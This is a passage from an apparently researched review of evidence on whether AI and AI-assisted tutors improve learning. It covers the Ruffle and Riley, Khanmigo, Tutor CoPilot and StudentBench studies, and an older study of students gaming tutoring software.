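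In the first of two experiments, users rated Ruffle and Riley more helpful for understanding (5.8 on a 7-point scale) than two simpler question-and-answer chatbots (4.4 each), and enjoyed the session more. Test scores did not differ significantly between the three chatbots, or between any of them and reading alone. The second experiment used questions that demanded more understanding and compared Ruffle and Riley only with reading.

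| | Reading | Ruffle and Riley |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 38 | 34 |
| Average time | 5.5 minutes | 20.8 minutes |
| Gain on a six-question test | 2.16 | 1.94 |
| Self-rated engagement (1–7) | 5.05 | 5.50 |
| Self-rated knowledge before the lesson (1–7) | 1.74 | 2.35 |
| Self-rated knowledge after it (1–7) | 3.21 | 4.00 |

The tutor took nearly four times as long and produced no detectable extra learning. The difference in engagement could easily be chance. At the end, people rated both what they had known beforehand and what they knew afterwards. The tutor's users rated their knowledge afterwards significantly higher, but they also rated their earlier knowledge higher, so the rise was about the same in both groups (1.65 against 1.47).

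The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a benefit of about half a question. But a tutor that takes an extra 15 minutes should help more than that, since readers could have spent the time rereading the text.

The transcripts suggest that the result was poor partly because Ruffle accepted incomplete explanations. It moved on when a learner mentioned cellular respiration without explaining what goes into it or comes out. The conversations were friendly, coherent and factually correct, but a conversation can be all of these while the learner skips the difficult part.

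Among the roughly 30 people whose conversations Schmucker and colleagues analysed, those who wrote more words of explanation had larger normalised gains (a correlation of 0.40), while those who asked for more help tended to have smaller ones (−0.34). The number of messages was only weakly correlated with gain (0.11). The first correlation is plausible because this tutor is meant to make people explain things. However, it is one of 20 in the same table, and with so few people the true value could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.65. It could also arise because people who have understood a text have more to write about it.

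### What students write to Khanmigo

Khan Academy has enough conversations to study this on a larger scale. Weatherholtz, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Engagement in GenAI Tutor Conversations*, sorted students' conversations with Khanmigo by how much thinking the student contributed. A *passive* student replies "yes" or "idk", or tries to get the tutor to give the answer. An *active* student carries out the steps the tutor suggests. A *constructive* student adds something, such as an explanation or a targeted question. The judge model that sorted the conversations agreed with a human expert about as well as two experts agreed with each other.

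The researchers then checked whether the student got the next item on the same skill right. They compared conversations by the same student, to avoid comparing keen students with reluctant ones, and adjusted for the skill and earlier results. Students were 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to get the next item right after an active conversation than after a passive one, and about 10 points more likely after a constructive one. The estimate for constructive conversations is too imprecise to show that they are better than active ones.

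The unadjusted figures for the 2,168 students in the main analysis give some reason for caution.

| Student's part in the conversation | Share of all tutor use | Previous item right | Next item right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 72.2% | 69% | 69% |
| Active | 21.6% | 72% | 75% |
| Constructive | 0.7% | 79% | 81% |

Most of the difference in success was there before the conversation began. Among the 191 students who had all three kinds of conversation, success rose by 3 points from the item before a passive conversation to the item after it, by 3 points for active conversations and by 2 points for constructive ones.

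The advantage in the larger group remains after the model is adjusted for the previous answer. But one answer is weak evidence of how well Ana understands brackets today. If she nearly has the idea, she can explain her reasoning to the tutor and will probably get the next equation right, whereas if she is lost, she types "idk" and gets it wrong. Comparing Ana only with herself doesn't remove this problem, because her understanding changes from one exercise to the next.

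Students used Khanmigo again on about two thirds of the next items, so these were not an unaided test either. The extra help could account for part of the apparent learning. Weatherholtz and colleagues adjust for this but acknowledge that it could explain some or all of the effect.

### Getting the answer without the thinking

The clearest warning sign in a learner's behaviour is *gaming the system*, which means getting right answers by exploiting a tutoring program's help and feedback. In 2004, before tutors used language models, *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, by Baker, Corbett and colleagues, reported on 70 pupils aged about 12 to 14 who were learning to draw scatterplots with a tutoring program. Observers watched each pupil for 20 seconds at a time, about eight times in all. Some pupils gamed the system, for instance by clicking through the hints until the program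 gave the answer, or by entering 1, 2, 3, 4 until it accepted one.

Pupils spent only 3% of their time gaming the tutor, but those who did it more scored lower on the test afterwards (a correlation of −0.38). This correlation was slightly stronger than that between the pre-test and the final test (0.32), and it remained after adjustment for earlier achievement. Chatting about other things took up 11% of the time and was more weakly correlated with lower scores (−0.19), a result that could be due to chance. Pupils who talked more to the teacher or a classmate about the work, which most observers would count as a good sign, also had lower scores (−0.24). These pupils gamed more too, and may have been asking other people for answers.

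All eight frequent gamers had low pre-test scores, so gaming could just be what pupils do when they know very little. To check this, Baker and colleagues compared them with 24 pupils who had started just as low and never gamed. The gamers averaged 44% on the final test, and the others averaged 68%. With only eight gamers, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10), and pupils who game probably differ in other ways from those who don't.

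An AI tutor's feedback can similarly look effective when students copy answers from it. In *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, when programming students acted on advice from the newer of two tutors, they applied it correctly 79% of the time if the message revealed the answer and 53% of the time if it didn't. The researchers think students were copying.

That study checked its measures against students' own ratings of the feedback, which it acknowledges do not measure learning. The ratings are also not a very independent check. The top rating was "helpful, all fixed", so students were partly reporting whether their code now worked, which is close to what the share of correctly applied advice already records. The rubric scores and students' use of the feedback each explained only about 0.5% of the variation in the ratings, by a standard measure of fit.

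### Human tutors with an AI at their side

In one large randomised trial, tutors' teaching moves and pupils' results both improved. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested a button that shows human tutors suggested replies when a pupil makes a mistake. GPT-4 writes the suggestions, following strategies drawn from experienced teachers, and the tutor can edit or ignore them. The researchers randomly assigned 783 online tutors to have the button or not, and followed 1,013 pupils in grades 3 to 6 for about seven weeks.

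Pupils had to pass a short quiz on each lesson's topic before moving on. They passed in 66% of sessions when their tutor had the button and in 62% when the tutor didn't. Among tutors with low ratings from their employer, the pass rate was 65% with the button and 56% without it. Tutors with the button also asked pupils to explain more often and gave less generic praise, such as "That's a good try!", according to classifiers that labelled their messages. The odds of each changed by about 10%.

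These changes in wording were too small to explain the result convincingly. Tutors sent about 58 messages per session, and only 3% asked the pupil to explain something, so a 10% rise means about one extra request every six sessions. Generic praise fell by about one message every two sessions. The suggestions may have improved the tutors' explanations and hints in ways that the labels don't capture. Wang and colleagues note that they randomised access to the tool, so the trial can't show which strategy helped.

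Pupils in both groups rated their sessions nearly 4.8 out of 5 on average, so the ratings had almost no room to rise and would not have revealed the improvement.

The quizzes were also a narrower measure than the trial's registered outcome, the pupils' year-end mathematics test. The researchers found no significant effect on that test, but the trial had little chance of detecting one because pupils kept switching between tutors with and without the button. Using the relationship between quiz and year-end scores in an earlier year, the researchers estimate that a full year with the tool might raise year-end scores by 0.024 SD.

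### What tracks learning, and how closely

| Feature of the conversation | Link with a later result | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Learner gets practice problems right (GRE, quantitative) | 5.6 points more gain per 10 problems | Stronger students get more right |
| Learner exploits hints and feedback (scatterplots) | Correlation of −0.38 with the test | The frequent gamers were few and knew little |
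| Learner writes more explanation (Ruffle and Riley) | Correlation of 0.40 with gain | About 30 people, one of 20 correlations |
| Learner is active, not passive (Khanmigo) | 4 to 5 points on the next item | Understanding may come first, and help continued |
| Tutor makes more of the recommended moves (GRE) | No correlation across 12 tutors | Far too few tutors |
| Tutor asks for more explanations (Tutor CoPilot) | Rose alongside a 4-point gain in quiz passes | The tool changed other things too |

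The first four rows describe what the learner does, and they are the only features with a measured link to learning. The links are moderate at best. A correlation of −0.38 accounts for about 14% of the variation in test scores, and part of that probably reflects which pupils choose to game the system. No study here shows that a particular move by an AI tutor makes people learn more. *Exploring LLMs for Predicting Tutor Strategy and Student Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) cites four earlier studies that used tutors' moves to predict students' results, but a move can predict success only because tutors use it with students who are already doing well.

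To test whether a tutoring move helps, researchers would have to randomly assign some learners to a tutor that uses it and others to a tutor that doesn't. *StudentBench* came close to this when it tested short and detailed instructions for its AI tutor. The detailed version told the tutor to let students try before giving hints, guide them to their own mistakes, and ask for explanations and predictions, all of which most rubrics reward. In a pilot with three models, students gained 8.9 points with the detailed instructions and 14.3 with the short ones. With two later models, students gained more with the detailed instructions, by 3.6 and 4.6 points after adjustment. None of the differences within a single model was statistically significant, and the later groups took part at different times, so neither result shows whether the moves help.

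Reliably detecting a difference of 2 points, or about half a question, would take roughly 1,000 students with each version of the tutor, because gains in this study had a standard deviation of about 16 points. Such a test is feasible, since it would need about as many AI sessions in total as this study divided among its 13 tutors.
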